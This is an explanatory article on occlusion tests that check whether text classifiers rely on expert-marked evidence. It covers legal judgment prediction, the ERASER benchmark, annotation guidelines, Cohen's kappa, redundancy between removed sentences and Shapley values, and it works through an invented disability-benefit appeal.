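# Occlusion tests of whether text classifiers rely on the evidence experts consider relevant

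## What removing expert-marked evidence can show about a classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "approved" or "dismissed" for a legal appeal. It usually learns from thousands of correctly labeled documents. For a new document, it gives each label a probability, called its confidence in that label, and predicts the label with the highest probability.

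An occlusion test shows which parts of a document a classifier's confidence depends on. The tester removes or hides a part, runs the classifier again on the rest, and compares the two outputs. In one form of the test, a subject expert first marks the sentences that count as evidence for or against the document's correct label. These sentences are called the document's rationale. If the classifier's confidence falls when the rationale is removed, its prediction depended on text the expert considers relevant.

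A classifier's accuracy, the share of documents it labels correctly, doesn't show whether it relies on the evidence experts consider relevant. A classifier learns whatever features of the text go along with the labels in its training data, and some of these are shortcuts, which predict the label without being a valid reason for it. In *ILDC for CJPE*, Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021) removed judges' names from their collection of Indian Supreme Court cases because legal experts advised them that a judge's identity can be a strong indicator of the outcome. The same experts thought that a model with access to the names could have predicted more accurately, though it would have done so for a reason no court could accept. A shortcut can be only a few words long. In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) replaced the lower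 court's name in Swiss appeals with another court's name, and some predictions changed even though the name made up only about seven words in a text of 350.

An invented document makes the test concrete. It is an appeal against the refusal of a disability benefit:

1. The claimant, a warehouse worker aged 52, applied for disability benefit in March.
2. The Northfield benefits office refused the application in May.
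3. A hospital specialist found that she cannot stand for more than ten minutes.
4. She filed this appeal within the time limit.
5. She has worked for the same employer for nineteen years.
6. The office relied on a report by its own assessor.
7. The assessor wrote that report without examining her.
8. She lives with her husband and an adult son.
9. The office asks the tribunal to uphold the refusal.
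10. The claimant asks for payment from the date of her application.

The classifier correctly predicts "approved" with a confidence of 0.90. An expert in benefits law marks sentence 3 because it is medical evidence that the claimant qualifies, and sentence 7 because it undermines the evidence against her. Removing both sentences lowers the confidence in "approved" by 0.30, to 0.60. Removing two unmarked sentences instead lowers it by an average of 0.03, to 0.87. If removing any two sentences had lowered the confidence to about 0.60, the test would have shown only that this classifier does badly on shortened documents.

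### Where the method comes from

Occlusion tests came to text classification from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier had located the object in a picture or was using the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the prediction stayed "pomeranian" for most positions, but it became "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and not the ball. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel. It is therefore worth testing the output as well as looking inside the network.

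Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased one word at a time from sentences in film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) of the correct label. Erasing "masterpiece" or "dreadful", which clearly express an opinion of the film, produced some of the largest changes. They also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. Trying every combination would take too long for all but very short texts, so they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to find an approximate answer.

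Having a person mark the relevant evidence in advance, which neither of these studies did, is an older idea that began as a way to train classifiers. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had an annotator highlight the phrases in film reviews that gave reasons to see or avoid the film. From each review they made contrast examples, which were copies with one highlighted phrase deleted. They reasoned that a correct model should be less confident in its classification of a copy, because the copy lacks evidence that the annotator found significant. They therefore trained a support vector machine, a classifier that here learned one weight per word, to score each original higher than its copies by a set margin. Accuracy on unseen reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

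A test with expert-marked evidence applies the same expectation to a classifier that has already been trained. In another of their experiments, ordinary classifiers trained on reviews without the highlighted phrases did significantly worse than those trained on whole reviews, but those trained on the highlighted phrases alone did worse still. The unmarked text therefore carried a good deal of useful information, so there is no reason to require that confidence collapse when the marked sentences are removed. The remaining confidence of 0.60 in the benefit appeal is not in itself a sign of a problem.

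### Testing an explanation and testing a model

The same subtraction can test either a classifier or an explanation method, and the literature does not always distinguish the two uses. Much of the work on occlusion concerns explanation methods, which pick out the words or sentences supposed to have produced a prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, adapts the contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues by deleting the text that the model or explanation method selected, rather than the text that people marked. If the classifier's confidence hardly changes, the explanation identified the wrong text, but the classifier may still be sound.

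Suppose an explanation method identifies sentences 5 and 8 of the benefit appeal, on the claimant's employer and her household, as the grounds for "approved". If the classifier's confidence stays close to 0.90 without them, the explanation has failed. Removing sentences 3 and 7 tests the classifier instead, because the expert marked them as evidence about the appeal and made no claim about the classifier. A small drop in confidence would have counted against the classifier, since it would have reached its answer with little help from the evidence the expert considers decisive.

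Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define the plausibility of an explanation as how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of film reviews in several ways for the same classifier. One ranking used attention weights, internal quantities that set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. Another used LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the input. The attention ranking was more plausible, since it agreed better with the human marks (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the LIME ranking was more faithful, since deleting its highest-ranked words lowered the classifier's confidence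 more (by 0.187 against 0.129, averaged over several amounts of deleted text). Deleting words at random lowered it by 0.058.

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will trust the prediction for reasons the model did not use. They conclude that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need one. They also reject human-provided correct answers as a standard, because an explanation method has to work even when the model is wrong, and such answers bias the evaluation towards what the model *should* have done.

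Expert-marked evidence can still be used to test a classifier, because the test doesn't treat agreement with the expert as proof that an explanation is faithful. The expert marks the evidence the model should use, and the tester removes it and measures the change in the model's output to see whether the model did use it. No human judges that change. One could also say that the marked sentences are plausible by construction, and that the drop in confidence measures how faithful they would be as an explanation of this particular classifier.

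One of Jacovi and Goldberg's warnings does apply here. They say methods that score each part of an input, and the erasure tests that check those scores, rest on the assumption that the parts contribute independently. They decline to endorse that assumption. It fails in a small way in the benefit appeal, because sentence 7 contains the phrase "that report", which refers to nothing once sentence 6 is removed.

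### Two designs, and the Indian court cases

A tester can use expert marks at the start of an occlusion test or at the end. In the first design, applied above to the benefit appeal and by Santosh and colleagues to the Swiss rulings, the tester uses the marks to choose what to remove, then measures the change in the classifier's confidence. In the second, the tester occludes each part of the document in turn, ranks the parts by their effect, and only then measures how much the most influential ones overlap with the expert's choice. For example, if sentences 2 and 3 were the most influential in the appeal, they would share one sentence with the expert's pair, out of three chosen in total. The Jaccard similarity (shared items divided by all items chosen) would be one third.

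Malik and colleagues followed the second design. They collected about 35,000 cases from 1947 to April 2020, removed the closing passages that state the decision, and had classifiers predict whether the court accepted or rejected the appeal. Five experts, a law professor and his students, independently predicted the outcomes of 56 of the cases, marked the sentences that explained each outcome, and ranked those sentences by importance. The experts' predictions matched the court's decision in 94% of cases on average, while the best classifier reached 78%.

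That classifier works on two levels, because the cases are too long for it to process in one piece. A first network (XLNet) turns each chunk of 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, into a vector, and a second network (a BiGRU) combines the vectors into a prediction. The occlusion follows the same two levels:

- The researchers masked one chunk vector at a time and computed how far the probability of the originally predicted label fell. They kept the chunks with a positive score, those whose absence made the classifier less sure.
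- Within each of these chunks they masked one sentence at a time, took the change in the first network's raw score for that label, and divided it by the length of the sentence.
- They selected roughly the top 40% of sentences in each chunk as the machine's explanation, and compared this selection with the marks of each expert.

| Measure of overlap | Lowest of the five experts | Highest |
|---|---|---|
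| Jaccard similarity | 0.317 | 0.333 |
| Shared text divided by the longer selection | 0.350 | 0.414 |
| Shared text divided by the shorter selection | 0.589 | 0.834 |
| ROUGE-L (longest word sequence common to both) | 0.407 | 0.444 |

Malik and colleagues read these figures as showing a wide gap between how a machine and a legal expert would explain a judgment. The one row of high values is weak evidence against this reading, because it divides the overlap by the length of the shorter selection. That gives a high value whenever one selection contains most of the other, however much else the longer one contains. For Expert 4, the value is 0.834 when divided by the shorter selection and 0.350 when divided by the longer, so the longer selection must have been more than twice as long as the shorter.

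The program and the experts may agree even less than their Jaccard similarity of 0.32 or 0.33 suggests, because some overlap would occur by chance. If an expert marked 40% of a document and a program chose 40% of it at random, they would share about 16% of the text and cover about 64% between them, for a similarity of 0.25. In *Explanation Extraction from Hierarchical Classification Frameworks for Long Legal Documents*, Prasad, Dkaki and Boughanem (2024) report that experts marked an average of 1,586 words, over all ranks, in documents that average 3,716 words. The calculation is rough, since the procedure skipped chunks with negative scores and so selected less than 40% of some documents. The published comparison doesn't include a random selection of the same length, which makes the scores hard to interpret. The most influential chunks also lay near the end of the cases, where courts tend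 to set out their reasons, so a rule that picked late sentences might have agreed with the experts fairly well.

An overlap score also depends on both the classifier and the procedure that ranks and selects the sentences, so it cannot show which of them caused a poor result. Prasad and colleagues kept the same classifier and the same 56 cases but changed the procedure, weighting each sentence's score by the influence of its chunk and selecting fewer sentences. Measured against the experts' three highest ranks of evidence, ROUGE-L rose by 3.9 points out of 100 on average and Jaccard similarity by 1.9. The first design avoids this problem because the expert chooses the sentences beforehand, but it tests only the sentences the expert marked. If the classifier took most of its confidence from the name of the Northfield office, removing sentences 3 and 7 would not reveal that, while occluding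 every sentence in turn would have a good chance of doing so.

The Indian figures are for classifiers from 2021, and prediction has improved since. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) reports that a later model, INLegalLlama, predicts judgments with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 90%. The expert marks are still in use, and *Vichara* (2026) evaluates both predictions and explanations on the same 56 cases.

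### What a drop in confidence proves

A fixed classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so if only sentences 3 and 7 are removed, their removal must have caused the drop from 0.90 to 0.60. Removing two other sentences lowers the output by only 0.03 on average, so the shorter length is unlikely to be the cause. The prediction therefore depended on something in sentences 3 and 7.

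The test does not show what in sentence 3 the classifier relied on. The expert marked the sentence because a person who cannot stand for ten minutes cannot do warehouse work. The classifier may have learned only that successful appeals often contain the words "hospital specialist". In that case, removing the sentence would produce the same drop in confidence, but the classifier would be just as confident if the specialist had found that the claimant could stand all day. Replacing the finding with its opposite would distinguish the two possibilities.

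Li and colleagues found real cases of this kind among the words whose removal improved a prediction. One review praises "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", and removing "bonehead" moved the classifier towards the correct label, strongly positive. The classifier had relied on the word, but as evidence against that label. A person marking the review might well have highlighted the whole phrase as evidence of praise.

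A small drop is even harder to interpret. If sentence 5 had repeated the specialist's finding, a classifier that relied on the medical evidence might still have had a confidence of 0.88 with sentences 3 and 7 removed.

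## Having experts mark the evidence

A repeated finding, like the one imagined in sentence 5 of the benefit appeal, hides a classifier's reliance on the evidence only if the expert leaves the repetition unmarked. If the expert marks both statements of the finding, the test removes both, and a small drop in confidence is a real sign that the classifier doesn't rely on the evidence as it should. The meaning of a drop therefore depends partly on the instructions the expert received.

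### Which passages to mark

Annotators can mark words, clauses, sentences or paragraphs. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, had a legal expert mark whole paragraphs in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. These judgments list the facts in numbered paragraphs, about 25 per case, that each make sense on their own. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, had two experts mark individual words in cases from the same court, because comparing whole paragraphs may overstate how closely a model and an expert agree. If the expert considers one clause relevant and the model responds to another in the same paragraph, they still match at the paragraph level.

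Small units are better for comparing marks but often worse for removing text. The decisive words in sentence 7 of the appeal are "without examining her". Removing only those words leaves "The assessor wrote that report", which turns a criticism of the report into a neutral statement. Removing "cannot stand for more than ten minutes" from sentence 3 leaves a fragment. Removing a long paragraph, on the other hand, may also remove a name or date that the classifier uses as a shortcut. For most documents the sentence is a reasonable compromise, and the expert can also underline the decisive words within it. Very short texts need smaller units. In the ERASER datasets of DeYoung and colleagues, the average marked passage has 1.8 tokens in e-SNLI, where the texts are pairs of short sentences, and 110 in BoolQ, where they are long Wikipedia articles.

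The instructions must also say whether to mark evidence against the correct label. Chalkidis and colleagues asked only for paragraphs that clearly indicated a violation the applicant could allege. Xu and colleagues' guidelines cover facts that make a finding of a violation more likely and facts that make it less likely, but their annotation tool had one label per article of the human rights convention, so the marks don't record which of the two effects each fact has.

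An occlusion test needs that information. An expert who looked for opposing evidence in the benefit appeal might mark sentence 6, since it shows that the office had a report behind its refusal. Removing sentence 6 should raise the confidence in "approved", while removing sentence 3 should lower it. If the tester removed both together, the two effects could cancel out, and a classifier that used both sentences correctly would appear to use neither. It is better for experts to mark both kinds of evidence under separate labels, as they did for the Swiss rulings. If they left opposing evidence unmarked, it would be among the sentences available for comparison.

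### What the expert should know about the outcome

An expert who knows the outcome can look for evidence for the correct label, as the test requires. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, told their expert which article was at issue and that the court had found it violated, but withheld the court's reasoning. But an expert may disagree with the outcome, and Xu and colleagues argue that the expert's explanation of it may then be biased. They therefore withheld the outcome and asked for a prediction as well as the marked evidence.

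Asking for a prediction also lets the tester check the expert. In the study by Chalkidis and colleagues, the expert read only the facts of 50 cases and named the articles that the applicants should have invoked. These choices matched the applicants' actual allegations with an F1 score of 92.3%, compared with 87.6% for the best model. When an expert predicts the wrong label, the expert may have marked evidence for that label, so the tester should report those documents separately.

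The court's written reasoning could help an expert find the facts that mattered to the judges. Chalkidis and colleagues tested how well the reasoning works without an expert by automatically collecting the paragraphs of facts that the judges cited in their decisions. In the 50 cases, the judges cited 31% of the paragraphs on average, while the expert marked 36%. The citations missed some evidence the expert had marked and included paragraphs cited for technical reasons, such as a national court's rejection of the applicant's claims. Even so, the models ranked in the same order whether they were scored against the citations or the expert's marks. Citations may therefore be good enough for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to what to remove, because the evidence they miss stays in the text. An expert could use the reasoning without copying its emphasis by seeing it only after the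 first round of marking, to check for omissions.

### All the evidence or only enough of it

An annotator can mark everything that supports the label or stop once the marks are enough to justify it. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, took the second approach for a task in which models fill in a missing word. The words their annotators marked had to be sufficient for a person to give the right answer, and compact, meaning that removing any one of them would change the answer or make it harder to find. Senior annotators scored each selection on both properties and returned the low-scoring ones for correction. The researchers discarded any selection that still scored too low after three rounds.

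Marks of this kind suit a test of sufficiency, which measures how well the marked text alone reproduces the original prediction, but not a test of comprehensiveness, which measures how much confidence drops when the marked text is removed. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives the example of a Wikipedia comment containing two personal attacks, of which the annotator marked one. The marked attack scored 1.0 for sufficiency, so the classifier was as confident with those words alone as with the whole comment. It scored 0.001 for comprehensiveness, because removing it left the other attack in place.

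The first score shows that the classifier used the marked attack. This classifier predicts "no attack" when it receives no text, so the marked words alone must have produced the prediction of an attack. The second score, taken alone, would wrongly suggest that the classifier ignored those words. A sound classifier should produce both results, since one attack is enough to make a comment an attack. The marking is at fault, even though the annotators had instructions to identify every attack in each comment.

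Annotation guidelines can cause the same problem. Xu and colleagues tell annotators to mark only one mention of a fact, usually the first, when a judgment repeats it to show that something happened regularly and one occurrence would be enough for the legal assessment. Their example is a long detention in which the courts keep repeating their original reasons. This is reasonable for a lawyer who wants to know which facts matter, but in an occlusion test the unmarked mentions stay in the text, so annotators should mark every mention.

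DeYoung and colleagues faced this problem when they assembled ERASER. They judged the existing marks in four of the seven datasets to be more or less complete and collected new ones for at least part of the other three.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Complete marks |
|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | New marks for all 200 test reviews, about 5 minutes each |
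| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | New marks for 199 test documents, about 21 minutes each |
| Evidence Inference | What effect a clinical trial reports for a treatment | New marks by medical professionals for 125 documents, about 31 minutes each |
| FEVER | Whether a source supports or refutes a claim | In the original data |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer to a question about a text is true | In the original data |
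| CoS-E | The answer to a multiple-choice question needing common sense | In the original data |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | In the original data |

The new marks covered much more text. In the validation data for film reviews, the marked share rose from 7.45% to 19.10%. In Evidence Inference it rose from 1.38% to 4.47%, and the average number of marked passages per question rose from 1.3 to 5.0. The comparison is inexact because the new marks covered only some of the documents and came from different annotators. But it suggests that a tester who relied on the original Evidence Inference marks would typically remove one passage and leave several others that support the same answer.

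Carton and colleagues, however, do not expect FEVER's marks to be complete, because each is one continuous passage that may not contain all the relevant information. Their results also show that incomplete marks do not always produce a small drop. With RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier they tested, the film reviews had the second-highest comprehensiveness of six datasets, although the annotators were not told to mark everything. The effect of a missed passage depends on how well it can replace the removed passages, which varies between documents.

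The expert who worked with Chalkidis and colleagues marked all the relevant paragraphs, but found on review that a subset of them was often sufficient to justify an allegation. Removing only part of a complete rationale may therefore change little, even if the classifier uses all of it. A tester who wants to measure both comprehensiveness and sufficiency can ask the expert to mark all the evidence, then indicate a smaller set that is sufficient on its own.

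### Labels whose evidence is an absence

Some labels are correct because the text lacks something. A Wikipedia comment is labeled "no attack" because it contains no attacks, so annotators have little or nothing to mark. Carton and colleagues found that annotators marked about 35% of the words in comments labeled as attacks and less than 5% in the others. One harmless comment, "makes sense . have a good one .", has no marks. Its comprehensiveness is 0 for any classifier, because the test removes nothing. Its sufficiency is high, at 0.971, but only because the classifier predicts "no attack" by default when it is given no text.

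Averaging documents that have no marks with the rest would distort the result. If half of the comments had no marks, the average drop would be half the drop for the marked comments. The tester should therefore report each label separately and leave out any label whose documents have no evidence to remove. DeYoung and colleagues excluded one such label, "not enough information", from FEVER and kept only claims that a source supports or refutes.

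Adding text is a better test for these labels. If the classifier recognizes attacks, inserting an insult into the harmless comment should change its prediction. If a tribunal dismissed an appeal for lack of medical evidence, inserting a specialist's finding should raise the classifier's confidence in "approved".

An absence is easier to handle when the text states it. Sentence 7 of the benefit appeal says that the assessor did not examine the claimant, so the expert can mark that sentence. The guidelines of Xu and colleagues include a similar example, in which courts relied on a classified note from a secret service and gave no details of it. A lawyer may consider the missing details decisive, and since the judgment mentions that they are missing, a tester can remove the text that says so.

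### Measuring agreement between annotators

One expert's marks may reflect personal habits, so it helps to have at least two experts mark some of the same documents. In the benefit appeal, the first expert marked sentences 3 and 7. Suppose a second expert marks sentences 1 and 3, because an inability to stand matters more for a warehouse worker. The two experts agree on eight of the ten sentences, since both marked sentence 3 and both left the same seven unmarked.

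Agreement of 80% sounds high, but most of it comes from sentences that hardly anyone would mark. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Each expert marked 20% of the sentences. If they had chosen at random, both would have marked a given sentence with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both would have left it unmarked with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The expected agreement is therefore 0.68. The observed agreement was 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, values from 0.2 to 0.4 count as fair, from 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate, and from 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial.

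DeYoung and colleagues report kappas from 0.62 for BoolQ and CoS-E to 0.85 for FEVER. For BoolQ, the film reviews and e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with the majority vote of a group that included that annotator, which makes agreement look higher than it would if they had compared two independent annotators. The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. Evidence Inference has no kappa because only one medical professional marked each document.

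When annotators can choose where a passage begins and ends, counting only exact matches is too harsh. If one expert marks "cannot stand for more than ten minutes" and another also includes the word "she", the passages differ but mean the same thing. DeYoung and colleagues therefore calculate the Jaccard similarity of the two passages, counted in tokens, and accept a match if it is above 0.5. In this example, the similarity is 7/8, or 0.875. They also calculate a token-level F1 score, which is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total length of the two selections. They use these measures to compare models with people, but the measures work equally well for comparing two experts. Both measures ignore text that neither person marked, so long stretches of irrelevant text cannot inflate them as they inflate simple percentage agreement. Neither measure corrects for chance, so it makes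 sense to report kappa as well.

### When experts disagree

Specialists can disagree far more than one would expect from the ERASER figures. The two experts in the study by Xu and colleagues had both worked or trained at the European Court of Human Rights, and they had refined the guidelines together on ten pilot cases. They then marked 40 more cases, separately for each article the applicant had invoked, which gave 76 pairs of case and article. Their kappa averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. They reached moderate agreement on only 13 of the 76 pairs. One expert marked an average of 485 words per pair, and the other marked 373.

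Xu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to missing information about the applicants' claims. Agreement was significantly lower for Article 6, the right to a fair trial, which has many parts that the task did not distinguish (average kappa 0.09). It was also lower for secondary claims that the court's database had left out (0.15). The remaining pairs averaged 0.26 to 0.28. Agreement tended to be lower when the statement of facts was longer. But it was higher for cases that had divided the judges, perhaps because later rulings had settled the law by the time the experts marked the cases. These are associations in a small sample, but they suggest that stating the legal question more precisely would remove some of the disagreement.

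Some disagreement would remain, because competent lawyers can justify an outcome in different ways. Merging their marks into one standard hides this disagreement. In the benefit appeal, both experts marked only sentence 3, which is probably strong evidence but is incomplete by either expert's standard. Including every sentence that either expert marked gives a more complete set, sentences 1, 3 and 7, but a drop might then come from occluding a sentence that one of the experts considers irrelevant.

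Running the test separately for each expert is more informative. If removing either expert's selection lowers the classifier's confidence much more than removing similar unmarked text, the conclusion doesn't depend on whose view the tester adopts. If only one selection has this effect, the tester should report that the classifier relies on what that expert considers relevant. As additional tests, the tester can remove only the sentences both experts marked, or every sentence that at least one of them marked. Each selection needs its own comparison text of similar length, because one expert may mark more text than the other.

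Xu and colleagues compared the experts' marks with the words that most influenced six models. The average kappas were 0.11 to 0.12 for one expert and 0.09 to 0.10 for the other. Every model agreed slightly better with the expert who had marked more text, so the difference may reflect the length of the marks more than their content. The experts' agreement with each other, a kappa of about 0.24, is a realistic point of comparison for these scores.

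The experts reported that they may have chosen the same facts but interpreted them differently, and so predicted different outcomes. If experts also wrote a short reason beside each mark, the tester could spot disagreements that identical marks hide, and would know how to rewrite the evidence for a follow-up test.

### Language models as substitutes for experts

Expert marking is slow and expensive. Namazov and colleagues limited their expert analysis to ten cases because the study cost thousands of euros, and in the training phase each annotator needed roughly an hour per decision. They also tested whether language models could take over part of the work. A legal expert judged whether each of 30 sets of passages, three from each case, was sufficient to conclude that a violation had occurred. Three models from 2024 then judged the same sets.

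Llama 3.1 agreed most closely with the expert, with a kappa of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), so the true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to substantial. Its kappa fell to 0.30 when it was shown some of the expert's earlier judgments. The models were also judging passages that someone else had selected, rather than finding all the evidence in a document.

Studies comparing how well people and models mark evidence give mixed results. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) reports an average token-level F1 of 48 out of 100 between two human annotators, and some models agreed with a human more closely than that. The comparison includes only cases in which a model produced a valid answer, and neither the people nor the models were told to mark all the evidence. In *SEER* (2025), which tests whether models can find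 the words that express an emotion, many models did better than the average crowd worker. The best of three workers still beat almost every model, by about 0.1 in F1 on the longer texts, but the researchers picked that worker separately for each example after seeing the results, which makes the standard demanding.

Other studies are less encouraging. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) compared how models and people mark the useful parts of documents found by a search, and found so much disagreement that it concludes models cannot replace human assessors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini marked few errors in summaries but was usually right about those it did mark. Such a model would be a poor annotator for an occlusion test, because accurate but incomplete marks cause the same problem as in the comment with two attacks.

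Models have improved a great deal since these experiments, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. But even a better model may mark a shortcut as evidence if it has learned the same shortcut as the classifier. The test will then count reliance on the shortcut as a success. This risk is greatest when the two models are closely related.

A tester can reduce these risks by first checking a model's marks against human ones. *LIME-LLM* (2026) calibrated its annotation procedure on a dataset with human marks, then wrote instructions for two other datasets using 30 hand-marked examples for each. It kept a model's marks only if the model had also predicted the correct label, and spot-checked the results. This filter removes many bad marks, but it also removes the documents the model mislabels, which may be the ones that most need an expert. For specialist documents, it is safer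 to have the expert mark the evidence and a language model search the rest of the text for repeated or missed evidence, which the expert then accepts or rejects.

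## Choosing how many sentences to remove at once

Once an expert has marked all the evidence in a document, the tester must decide whether to remove the marked sentences one at a time or together. This choice can reverse the test's conclusion about a classifier. In the benefit appeal, the expert marked sentence 3, which gives the specialist's finding, and sentence 7, which states that the office's assessor never examined the claimant.

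| Sentences removed | Confidence in "approved" | Confidence drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Removing both marked sentences shows that the classifier relies on them heavily. Removing only one lowers the confidence just a little, because the classifier can still use the other. A tester who removed one sentence at a time would therefore conclude that the classifier hardly uses the evidence, since removing two unmarked sentences already lowers the confidence by 0.03.

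### Evidence that can replace other evidence

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate the error with the logical expression "1 OR 1". An OR expression equals 1 if at least one of its values is 1, so if either value is hidden, the other still guarantees the result. Hiding one value at a time therefore suggests that both are irrelevant, although together they determine the result.

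Neural networks can behave the same way. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 changes nothing. They call this saturation. A classifier's confidence can also saturate. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if one piece of strong evidence has already brought it close to 1, a second can raise it only slightly.

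The tester can check how much of the effect comes from this ceiling by converting each confidence *p* to log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which has no upper limit. In the appeal, the separate drops in log-odds are 0.38 and 0.46, and the joint drop is 1.79. The joint drop is still more than twice the sum of the separate drops, so the ceiling explains only part of the apparent redundancy.

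Sometimes the redundancy is in the text itself. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) deletes single examples from puzzles about unfamiliar languages. In a Pali puzzle, one example contains the only occurrence of *hoti* ("is"), and two questions can't be answered without it. In an Abawiri puzzle, the words of the deleted example also occur elsewhere, so the puzzle can still be solved. Sentences 3 and 7 of the appeal, by contrast, contain different information. The classifier has learned to accept either as a reason for approval, and the expert must judge whether it should. A lawyer might say that the specialist's finding can justify an approval on its own but a flaw in the office's report cannot. In that case, the classifier is wrong to have a confidence of 0.86 without sentence 3.

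Language models that answer questions from several passages show both patterns. The questions in the HotpotQA dataset were written to need facts from two paragraphs. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) had the model Qwen-3 8B answer 51 of them with one supporting passage removed, then the other, then both. The average token-level F1 score fell by 0.205 and 0.186 for the single removals and by 0.493 for the joint removal. In 13.7% of the questions, only the joint removal made the answer worse. Jain and Vedam call those passages complementary, but they are redundant in the sense used here, since either one was enough. Joint removal hurt the answer more than the worse single removal did in only 19.6% of the questions, so redundancy was less common than the averages suggest.

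Removing a single sentence can also fail to distinguish evidence from other text. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) deleted a sentence of key evidence from one copy of a text and an equally long sentence without evidence from another. In 63–78% of the pairs in their development data, the model gave its original answer both times. In a later test on new questions, they compared how far the likelihood of the original answer fell in pairs with unchanged answers. It fell further without the evidence in only 53.9% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Their own measure, which compares the model's scores for every possible next token, identified the missing evidence in 82.7% of cases, so the deletions had affected the models even though the likelihood of the answer barely reflected it.

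### Evidence that works only in combination

Suppose a second classifier needs both sentences of the appeal to reach high confidence. Its confidence is also 0.90 on the full text and 0.60 with both sentences removed, but it is 0.62 without sentence 3 and 0.61 without sentence 7. Removing either sentence alone causes nearly the whole drop. Adding the separate drops of 0.28 and 0.29 therefore overstates the combined effect, because they total 0.57, nearly twice the joint drop of 0.30.

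Comparing the joint drop with the sum of the separate drops distinguishes the two classifiers. A joint drop larger than the sum suggests redundancy (0.30 against 0.09 for the first classifier), and a smaller one suggests dependence (0.30 against 0.57 for the second). If the joint drop equals the sum, each sentence contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present.

### What each option costs

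When a document has more than two marked sentences, the tester has several options. The table gives the number of classifier runs per document for each option. Only the last row counts the run on the full text, because the full text is one of its combinations.

| What the tester removes | Runs for *m* marked sentences | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 | *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All marked sentences together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
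| Each sentence alone | *m* | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Every pair | *m*(*m* − 1)/2 | 10 | 45 | 190 |
| Every set of *k* | *m*!/(*k*!(*m* − *k*)!) | 10 for *k* = 3 | 120 for *k* = 3 | 1,140 for *k* = 3 |
| Every combination of any size | 2^*m* | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Removing every pair of sentences reveals redundancy between two sentences, but not among three. If a judgment states a decisive fact three times, the classifier still has one of the statements after any two are removed. Pooling the pairs from many documents also gives more weight to documents with more marked sentences, since a document with 20 contributes 190 pairs and a document with two contributes one. The totals for the Swiss rulings have the same problem. Testers can avoid it by averaging within each document first.

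Testing every combination lets the tester calculate Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among its contributors. The tester starts with all the marked sentences removed, puts them back one by one, and records how much the confidence rises each time. A sentence's Shapley value is the average rise it produces over all possible orders. For the first classifier, sentence 3 raises the confidence by 0.25 if it is put back first (from 0.60 to 0.85) and by 0.04 if it is put back second (from 0.86 to 0.90), so its value is 0.145. The value of sentence 7 is 0.155, and the two values add up to the joint drop of 0.30.

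*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, argues that Shapley values give the most complete explanation among the techniques it compares. It also warns that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to correlated features that matter as a group. Shapley values correct that error but don't distinguish redundancy from dependence. For the second classifier, sentence 3 raises the confidence by 0.01 if it is restored first and by 0.28 if it is restored second, which again averages 0.145, and sentence 7 again gets 0.155, so the two classifiers have identical Shapley values even though they use the evidence in opposite ways.

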